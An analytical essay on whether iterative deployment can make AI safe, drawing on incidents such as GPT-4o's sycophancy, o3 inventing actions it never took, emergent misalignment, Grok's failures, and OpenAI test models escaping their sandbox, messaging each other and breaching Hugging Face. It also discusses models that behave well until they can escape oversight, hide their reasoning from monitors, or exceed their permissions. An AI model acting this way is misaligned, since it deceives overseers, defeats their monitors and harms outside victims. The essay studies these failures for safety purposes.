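Models that can recognize a test make this worse. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2, which identified at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real conversations. The model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 27% of samples from tests designed to provoke scheming, compared with 0.018% in ordinary use. The researchers also found signs that this awareness influenced the model's decisions, though recognizing a test does not by itself mean that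 a model behaves better because of it. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 69* reports a similar warning in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed.

This is an argument for release as long as the harm is recoverable, because real use shows how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. Replayed conversations can show some of this too, since GPT-5.2 mistook them for tests no more often than it mistook real conversations for tests. But neither replay nor release gives a model every opportunity it might have later. A model that behaved well until it had a realistic chance of escaping human control could pass the tests, the replay and a small release, and build up a long record of good behavior.

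OpenAI can sometimes detect deception by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Its researchers warned that future models might write reasoning that is harder to understand or learn to hide their intentions, in which case having more conversations to examine would not make up for being less able to spot deception in them.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He never denied that they can learn from earlier mistakes with weaker systems, but nobody would survive to learn from a mistake on that try. He thought that with unlimited retries, humanity would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound.

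He also gave a reason why developers might not learn enough from earlier models. Some problems, such as a model behaving well in order to deceive its developers, appear only once the model is capable enough. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. By then, developers may no longer be able to learn much from good behavior. The half is a guess, as he made clear, but the difficulty doesn't depend on the exact figure. Developers could try to provoke later problems ahead of time in the laboratory, but to rely on this they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them closely enough for the solutions to carry over, and solve them.

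Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that the first critical try must succeed, but objected that Yudkowsky often moved from this to the different claim that people cannot learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal from trial and error with weaker systems. He also thought progress would be gradual enough for earlier AI to transform research, or do serious damage in more ordinary ways, before any system could overpower humanity with exotic technology. The last advance before the critical try would then be smaller, and researchers would have better tools for handling it.

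*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends the opposite view, that general intelligence is either present or absent. The essay argues that iteration may fail even if general intelligence starts out weak. At first the general part of the system controls very little, so researchers mostly learn how to manage the rest. By the time the general part dominates, the system is probably smarter than the researchers. The argument relies on analogies, such as the sharp line between machines that can run any computation and those that cannot. It shows how small visible steps could conceal a large internal change, but it doesn't show that AI develops this way.

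A more hopeful possibility is to use iteration to make mistakes recoverable. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, written after a challenge from Wentworth, asks whether a lab with a fairly powerful and mostly controllable AI could work step by step towards one that is fully corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it and shut it down. If so, each success would make the next mistake easier to survive. The author still thought that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

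Christiano's reply is the strongest of these because it doesn't require a lab to survive a failed critical try. But the lab still has to judge which lessons will carry over, which is difficult and close to what Yudkowsky meant by alignment mindset. Christiano also conceded that a lab can push ahead without first solving a problem, and that this makes the institutional side of alignment much harder. A careless lab could collect the same evidence as a careful one and ignore it.

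### Who decides when to stop

Mowshowitz wrote that iterative deployment can be great "if and only if" a lab uses it partly to find out when to stop. OpenAI has shown it can make some time for repairs. In August 2026 it reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. But releasing models can also leave a lab with less time. Mowshowitz called ChatGPT a starting gun that greatly increased spending on AI, and noted that rivals can learn from a released model by imitating its outputs. By releasing models, a lab that expects a dangerous year gives up lead time in exchange for lessons about safety.

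The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objected to letting the companies decide at all. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), he imagined a drug company announcing "gradual iterative deployment" of a medicine with known safety problems, which nobody would accept. Before selling a drug for general use, a company must test it on volunteers who have given informed consent and show that it is safe and effective.

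The drug comparison counts less against iterative deployment than Mizrahi suggests. As he mentions, researchers continue to study drugs after approval, and they have the same statistical reason to do so. A trial with 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of revealing a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, but only about a 3% chance if it affects one in 100,000. In one respect, though, the comparison understates the difficulty of testing AI, because a model, unlike a drug, may recognize that it is being tested.

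The main difference is who bears the burden of proof. A drug company has to persuade a regulator before release, whereas Brundage complained that the 2025 statement put the burden on OpenAI's critics. In 2023, OpenAI had endorsed independent audits before release. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calling for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Such rules would make AI regulation more like drug regulation if they let someone outside the lab block a release.

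## What have users and outside researchers found that developers missed?

OpenAI's case for learning from use depends on people outside the lab noticing what its tests missed, and they often do so quickly. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and in less than 24 hours users baited it into praising Hitler, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In February 2023 Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users. A week later the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and Microsoft cut conversations to five turns.

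Both failures were embarrassing and easy to see. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of what outsiders add and what happens after they find something.

| Failure | Who found it, and how soon | What the developer had to go on | Response | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users (April 2025) | Users, within days | Good test results, some uneasy testers | OpenAI restored the previous version | Yes for that update, but staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o before |
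| o3 invents actions it never took (April 2025) | Transluce, around the time of release | More false claims than from o1 | o3 stayed available | A later OpenAI model still misdescribed its use of a tool |
| Training on bad code makes GPT-4o malicious in general (early 2025) | Betley and colleagues, after about nine months | OpenAI credits them with the discovery | 120 good examples reversed it in an experiment | Yes for that altered model, but bad training data can still cause it |
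| Grok calls itself "MechaHitler" (July 2025) | Users of X, within a day | Another scandal two months earlier | xAI removed old code and published new instructions | xAI was correcting new faults by 15 July |
| Grok undresses people in photos (from December 2025) | Users of X, within days | X's risk reports had left Grok out | X restricted the feature in January | Gaps remained in January, and explicit images in June |

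### The GPT-4o update

When OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, the chatbot had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It praised them, but it also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to Bloomberg, as cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

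OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, explained in unusual detail what had happened. To train such an update, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

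The automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Staff had also been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and some of the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

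OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

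OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy, and nobody had told it plainly what the problem was, so its managers were not burying a known danger. But they had enough information to wait. The testers' unease was a good reason to look further, and postponing a personality change for a week would have done little harm.

OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by how often users gave a thumbs-up, so a larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked to be flattered. OpenAI wrongly assumed that an answer people like is good for them. Under Yudkowsky's "alignment mindset", staff would write down assumptions of this kind and keep checking them.

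OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch even when the A/B test results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even small updates, since it had not announced this one. These are sensible changes, but OpenAI still decides whether a tester's misgivings are serious enough to block a launch.

### False claims about its own work

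OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in the same month, and had noticed a related problem before release. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, which describes its tests, reports that o3 makes more claims overall than its predecessor o1, and therefore more correct and more false ones. Futurism reported that on OpenAI's test of facts about people, o3 made things up about twice as often as earlier reasoning models, and the smaller o4-mini did so 48% of the time.

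Transluce, a nonprofit research company, found that o3 defended its invented results when users questioned them, which such a test could not show. The model even claimed that it had done the computation on a separate MacBook Pro and copied the answer into ChatGPT, though it had no laptop to use. Users can look up a birthday to check it, but they usually can't tell whether the model ran a calculation they asked for.

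OpenAI knew that o3 made more false statements, but Transluce showed that some of them were about the model's own work. Williams and colleagues later found the same problem in another OpenAI model, which presented calculations as searches.

### An experiment no customer would have tried

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with deliberate security holes, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread of bad behavior from a narrow subject to many others is called "emergent misalignment". *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's own study of the effect, credits Betley's team with discovering it.

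OpenAI repeated the experiment with other subjects. Its summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), describes training GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asking it for ten quick ways to make money. The model's first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. The effect also appeared in a reasoning model, o3-mini, when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers, and it was stronger in a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

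OpenAI could then look inside GPT-4o, which the discoverers could not do. It found a pattern of internal activity that is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal or the villain of a story. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. OpenAI proposed monitoring such patterns during training as an early warning.

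It also found that further training on only 120 examples of secure code brought the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code down to zero. But the score comes from a second model grading answers to a set of open-ended questions, so a zero means that no bad behavior showed up on those questions. Somebody also has to know that the model needs the extra training.

This case supports openness better than any of the others. Nobody had to be hurt before outside researchers found a general fact about how training goes wrong, and the developer turned that finding into a possible safeguard for later models. But the discovery required skilled researchers with an odd idea, and millions of ordinary conversations with GPT-4o would probably not have led to it.

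### Grok, twice

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which has a public account on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok denied the Holocaust and kept bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and published the prompt.

Publication didn't prevent the next failure. Late on 7 July, a software update fed Grok outdated instructions, and the chatbot began posting antisemitic content and calling itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt.

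By 15 July xAI was explaining two more faults, this time in its new model, Grok 4 (Willison, 2025). When asked for its surname, Grok searched the internet, found jokes about the previous week's scandal and answered "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion on a subject, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said and adopted that view. xAI changed the prompt again. Users had found each fault quickly and xAI had corrected it quickly, but the corrections had not prevented further faults.

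A far worse failure began on 29 December. According to a report on Newswav, X gave users a feature for altering real photos that day, and people used it to undress women and children. Requests rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualized images of women, or about 200,000 a day.

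The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, estimated that there were three million sexualized images, including 23,000 of children. It scaled up the figure for children from the 101 such images it found in a random sample of 20,000. Because of sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The Center counted revealing clothing such as swimwear as sexualized, so some of these images may be legal.

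X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January and restricted it further the following week. After that, Grok mostly refused to put women in bikinis on X, but it still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Its separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that Grok still hosted explicit images.

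It is hard to argue that X lacked information. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined the yearly reports that EU law requires X to write on the risks of its service. None of the three mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents. Vergnolle concluded that the company had removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

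Outside discoveries help a company that wants to know about its problems. OpenAI could have avoided its mistake, but it began to reverse the update four days after the rollout started, once the public had shown it the problem. At X, the owner was posting the images himself, and users and journalists told the company nothing it could not see on its own site. They also had no power to switch the feature off.

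### Reporting a flaw

The failures in ChatGPT and Grok all became public because people could post examples. A more careful researcher would tell the developer first, but that is harder than it sounds.

The law can hinder outside researchers before they have found anything to report. Testing a model's safeguards means trying to get around them, which can look like hacking. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programs for other firms, warned that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Looking for a way to steal data is clearly security research, but a prosecutor may not see testing whether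 a chatbot encourages anorexia the same way. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so a company could still sue.

In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a voluntary safe harbor for good-faith AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorized research, and to support the researcher if somebody else does. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI picks the members of its network of outside testers and commissions their work, which for some amounts to five or ten hours a year. Anthropic supports a researcher's right to publish a vulnerability but asks for notice first, so that they can agree on the timing.

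Bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws, cover a narrower range of problems than the name suggests. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many programs concentrate on traditional security vulnerabilities and exclude bias or misinformation. Some accept only invited researchers. Offensive or harmful answers often have to be reported through a separate feedback form, so the person who got ChatGPT to praise hunger would probably not have been paid.

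The same researchers compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organizations and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even though the same trick often works on several companies' models, so anyone who wants to warn all of them has to fill in a form for each. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that the forms existed. They concluded that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind flaw reporting for software.

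They also found that few of the forms explain what to do about sexual images of children, which can be a crime to possess even for someone who only wants to report them. An outsider who had deliberately tested Grok for this failure before December might have broken the law if the test produced such images, so the developer's own checks are hard to replace for this kind of harm.

Their remedy is a shared form with six required fields. It covers every kind of flaw, as Longpre and others had proposed in 2025, and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. It doesn't accept sexual images of children, but directs people to the proper authorities. Several organizations have agreed to receive reports, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design. The system is still voluntary, with an early demonstration version, and a company that receives a report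 has no duty to fix anything.

Legislators have so far concentrated on what developers must report. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, found that none of ten state bills on frontier AI includes a safe harbor for security researchers who use AI in their work. By late 2026, an outsider who finds a flaw has more places to report it than in 2023, but still depends largely on the company's goodwill for an investigation and for protection from legal action.

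### What outsiders catch, and who pays meanwhile

Users are very good at finding common, obvious failures. Anyone can recognize a Nazi slogan or a photo edited to undress someone, and a screenshot is enough to convince others. Users found these failures within hours or days of an update.

Users and outside researchers are slower to notice a problem when each answer looks fine on its own. Flattery feels like good advice to the person who receives it, which is probably why the users in OpenAI's A/B test approved of the new model. The public noticed the flattery once people began comparing their conversations. Harm that builds up over months of private conversations would be even harder for outsiders to spot, because only the company has all of them. OpenAI wrote that it had not fully recognized how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year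 earlier.

The public may not learn in time about some of the failures that motivate Yudkowsky's standard. Users can't see a spy copying the weights, a reckless order from the board, a model misbehaving inside the company before release, or a model that behaves well only until it has a real opportunity to do harm. The emergent misalignment experiments came closest to this kind of danger, and they did so by deliberately making a model worse. These experiments are a good reason to protect outside research, but that research doesn't replace a lab's own search for such problems.

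While outsiders collect the evidence, other people are harmed, and they may not be customers. Many of the women in Grok's pictures appeared to be ordinary users of X, and some were well-known actresses or musicians. On 5 January, one of them wrote, "I didn't give you my permission," and asked for her picture to be deleted. The next day X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

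Regulators have been slower than users and outside researchers. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations by January. In October Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, was still issuing updates on its Grok inquiry, and in December the European Commission had yet to conclude its own. Some people have sued, and one complaint alleges that xAI failed to use industry-standard safeguards. A member of the US House has also drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Damages could give a company a reason to look for such failures before its users do, but not when the harm would be so great that nobody could sue afterwards.

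## What happens when a model fails before it is released?

Outsiders caught the flattery in ChatGPT and the images from Grok because they could use the products. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. At this stage only the developer can catch failures, because customers have no access and outside researchers can't test a model they have never heard of. Some models are never released, so outsiders never get the chance to find their faults.

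OpenAI's risk rules also cover internal models less fully than external ones. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses catastrophic risks from models it has deployed externally, but does so for internal models only "in some cases", when the danger is that a model gets around oversight. However, if a model in development reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

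### A failure that the developer caught

The best case for internal use as a safety measure is the long-running model whose failures OpenAI described on 20 July 2026. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI monitored its use inside the company. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes exceeded its permissions. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to colleagues on Slack. It instead followed the published instructions for the task and posted the results on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already used the method in their own work.

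OpenAI had designed its tests for models that work for shorter periods, and many of its safeguards checked one action at a time. In a long session, each action can look acceptable even though the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it.

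OpenAI checked the repairs by replaying a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported that there had been no serious circumvention.

This is how learning from use should work, because few people had access, the harm was small, and OpenAI made repairs before letting staff use the model again. But on the day it published this account, OpenAI's security staff found evidence of a much worse failure, in which its models had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI has not said that the two cases involved the same model.

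### The Hugging Face incident

The other company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. One was a research prototype that it never intended to release. Another was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a version with stronger protections. OpenAI ran the tests in a closed environment that was supposed to keep the models off the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face in search of solutions to the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

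| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this activity, but training continues |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Responders trace the activity to a test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The models' activity knocks out an internal service | Responders find a serious break-in, repair the service and restart the tests |
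| 8 July | Models reach the internet again | OpenAI does not notice |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigates and begins to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in | It informs Hugging Face, then the public |

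OpenAI had about six weeks between the first warning and the break-in, and its staff saw part of the problem three times. The responders on 27 June recognized that the models had improvised a way to exchange messages, but the leaders who handled the July breakdown did not know about these messages or understand their significance. They fixed the weakness they had found, but the models found another way out within about a day of the restart.

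Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. By then the models had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face, an outsider, found this failure only because it was the victim, and it could not tell from the break-in alone whose models were involved.

OpenAI also took time to shut everything down. It stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version from the same family four days later.

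For several weeks, outsiders depended on OpenAI for an explanation. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July and said the company was still investigating. The full report appeared five weeks after the first disclosure, on the same day as a separate study of the models' behavior by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

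### Safeguards that were not running

In its released products, OpenAI instructs the model to stay within its task, uses classifiers to block dangerous requests, and can have a second model review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had not applied these protections to the tests. The company also had not turned on the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, although it used them for most of its staff's work with coding models and for many important training runs.

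OpenAI says that when it repeated the cybersecurity test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise other systems fell more than a hundredfold. It also says the reviewing model would have flagged many of the dangerous actions that led to the break-in.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some of the protections. It wanted to know the most its models could do, and it would have learned little about a model's ability to attack if the model refused to attack anything. But a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm would not have changed the results. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tests of this kind.

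Even a hundredfold reduction would not have made the tests safe. Suppose a model attacks something it shouldn't in one of every 100 attempts at a task, and safeguards cut this to one in 10,000. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks. If OpenAI ran the test ten times and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would still be about 59%. In this incident, one successful attack could also lead to many more, because the models shared what they had found.

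OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it was using in late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But for its review, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior, so the claim is weaker evidence of what the monitors of early July would have caught. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after receiving one two weeks before the break-in.

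Some of the causes were visible even earlier. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the prototype. In some cases the training had rewarded the model for cheating. The creators of the cybersecurity test had also warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed in their unauthorized messages.

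A lab with the alignment mindset that Yudkowsky described would have asked beforehand what a very persistent model does when it can't solve its task. OpenAI had a particular reason to ask, because its staff had already seen the long-running model look for ways around restrictions before the break-in. The company had built a monitor in response, but it didn't apply the same lesson in another part of its work.

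### A warning shot or a missed warning

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". On this reading, step-by-step development worked, because the dangerous behavior appeared in a research model before release, the damage was limited, and the company improved its training, monitoring and security as a result. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customers' data. If AI is going to get much more dangerous, it is far better to learn that a company can't contain its models when the victim is a website that can recover.

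Others put more weight on the weeks before the break-in. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded much of this, writing that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, wrote more generally in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that developers were meeting such problems with "afterthought, rather than forethought".

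The first reading is right that the failure was recoverable and led to repairs. But the failure doesn't support the claim that learning from use makes a lab's own adequacy unnecessary. Until 16 July, only OpenAI could notice what its models were doing, understand it and stop them. The long-running model caused little harm because the company watched it closely, while the cybersecurity tests went wrong because they were watched less closely and staff did not pass on what they saw.

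By August, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had disclosed security incidents involving their models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Meta said that a model still in development had gained access to the internet and hacked another organization's system. An independent company testing the model had set up the test incorrectly. Outside evaluators can catch a developer's mistakes, but this one's error gave the model an opportunity it would not otherwise have had.

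Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that every major AI lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents, though Anthropic said its guardrails prevented behavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

### Two pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards during development.

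The two-week pause that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though it had made them more urgent.

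OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring, which covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that this work needs. If the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff who let a test continue in June because they saw no need to stop it would have needed proof that it was safe to continue.

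On 20 September, another research model gained limited access to the internet during training. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI had become much faster at noticing trouble, yet it had restarted training with a shutdown system that did not work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concluded that the upgrades after the Hugging Face incident had been insufficient.

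OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The public learned of the pause several days after it began, and hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents, models that act on their own, had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, Transluce said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI said it expected to pause again as AI developed.

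During the second pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company acted before the public could encounter the problem, even though this meant giving up a launch on the eve of its annual developer conference.

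### Offline training and safety cases

In October OpenAI announced that it had cut off internet access for frontier models during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new environment. The models found ways to escape from isolated machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Finding such weaknesses through a deliberate search is much better than learning of them from another company's announcement, although the search can't rule out others.

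Yudkowsky's standard includes much the same measure, though he mainly wanted to keep spies out, while OpenAI wanted to keep its models in.

By November the company could also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This would have helped in September, when the shutdown failed, but not on 27 June, because nobody gave the order.

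OpenAI proposes to prevent poor decisions of this kind with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to defend its cybersecurity tests in writing before running them, including the assumption that the test environment would stay closed.

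OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability can bring behavior that nobody predicted.

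In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese journalist 卜 describes how the review should work. A second staff member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings and inform anyone affected as soon as possible.

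These rules address several of the summer's failures. With the dissenting report, for example, somebody has the job of asking what happens when a task is impossible. Individual vetoes help too, because a worried manager doesn't have to persuade the others. If three independent reviewers each had an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it about 88% of the time. In practice they would read the same documents and work under the same commercial pressure, so they would be more likely to miss the same things.

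The guidelines also call for giving auditors enough access to check the safety case and letting internal oversight bodies read it. But OpenAI's own managers hold the vetoes, and the company was still putting the rules into practice in late September.

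## Do several competing labs make up for each other's faults?

But OpenAI is not the only frontier lab, and if the others can contain the result of one lab's bad decision, no single lab has to be adequate. OpenAI's founders made a similar argument in December 2015. Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that some people wanted many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". Levy asked whether OpenAI's technology would also help Dr. Evil. Sam Altman answered, as quoted by Elektor, that most people are good and together contain the bad ones. He thought it far more likely that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor than that one AI would become a billion times more powerful than everything else.

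Scott Alexander objected within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a world so afraid of an atomic monopoly that its elites send every household instructions for building a bomb, and within a week both hemispheres are in ruins. One household's bomb can't protect anyone from another's, whereas Altman assumed that a good AI can stop a bad one.

Ilya Sutskever, another founder, accepted part of the objection in an email that Willison (2024) reproduced. He argued that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

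OpenAI has since kept the weights of its leading models private, so the only part of its founding argument that still applies is the claim that several builders are safer than one. Critics attacked that claim too, and *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that however dangerous DeepMind was on its own, a credible close competitor made it more dangerous.

### One failure or one success

Suppose that five labs each have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, independently of the others. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 0.99999. Having five labs instead of one is therefore much more dangerous if a single failure harms everyone, but much safer if a single success protects everyone.

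One lab's failure harms everyone if the world can't recover from it and the other labs can't contain it. Yudkowsky's scenario is one example, and a pandemic designed with a stolen model is another. But a success at one lab, such as a published method for detecting deception, can protect everyone if other labs can copy it.

Even if it is nearly certain that at least one of five labs will solve alignment, the other four still have to adopt the solution. If each does so independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all four do is only 66%.

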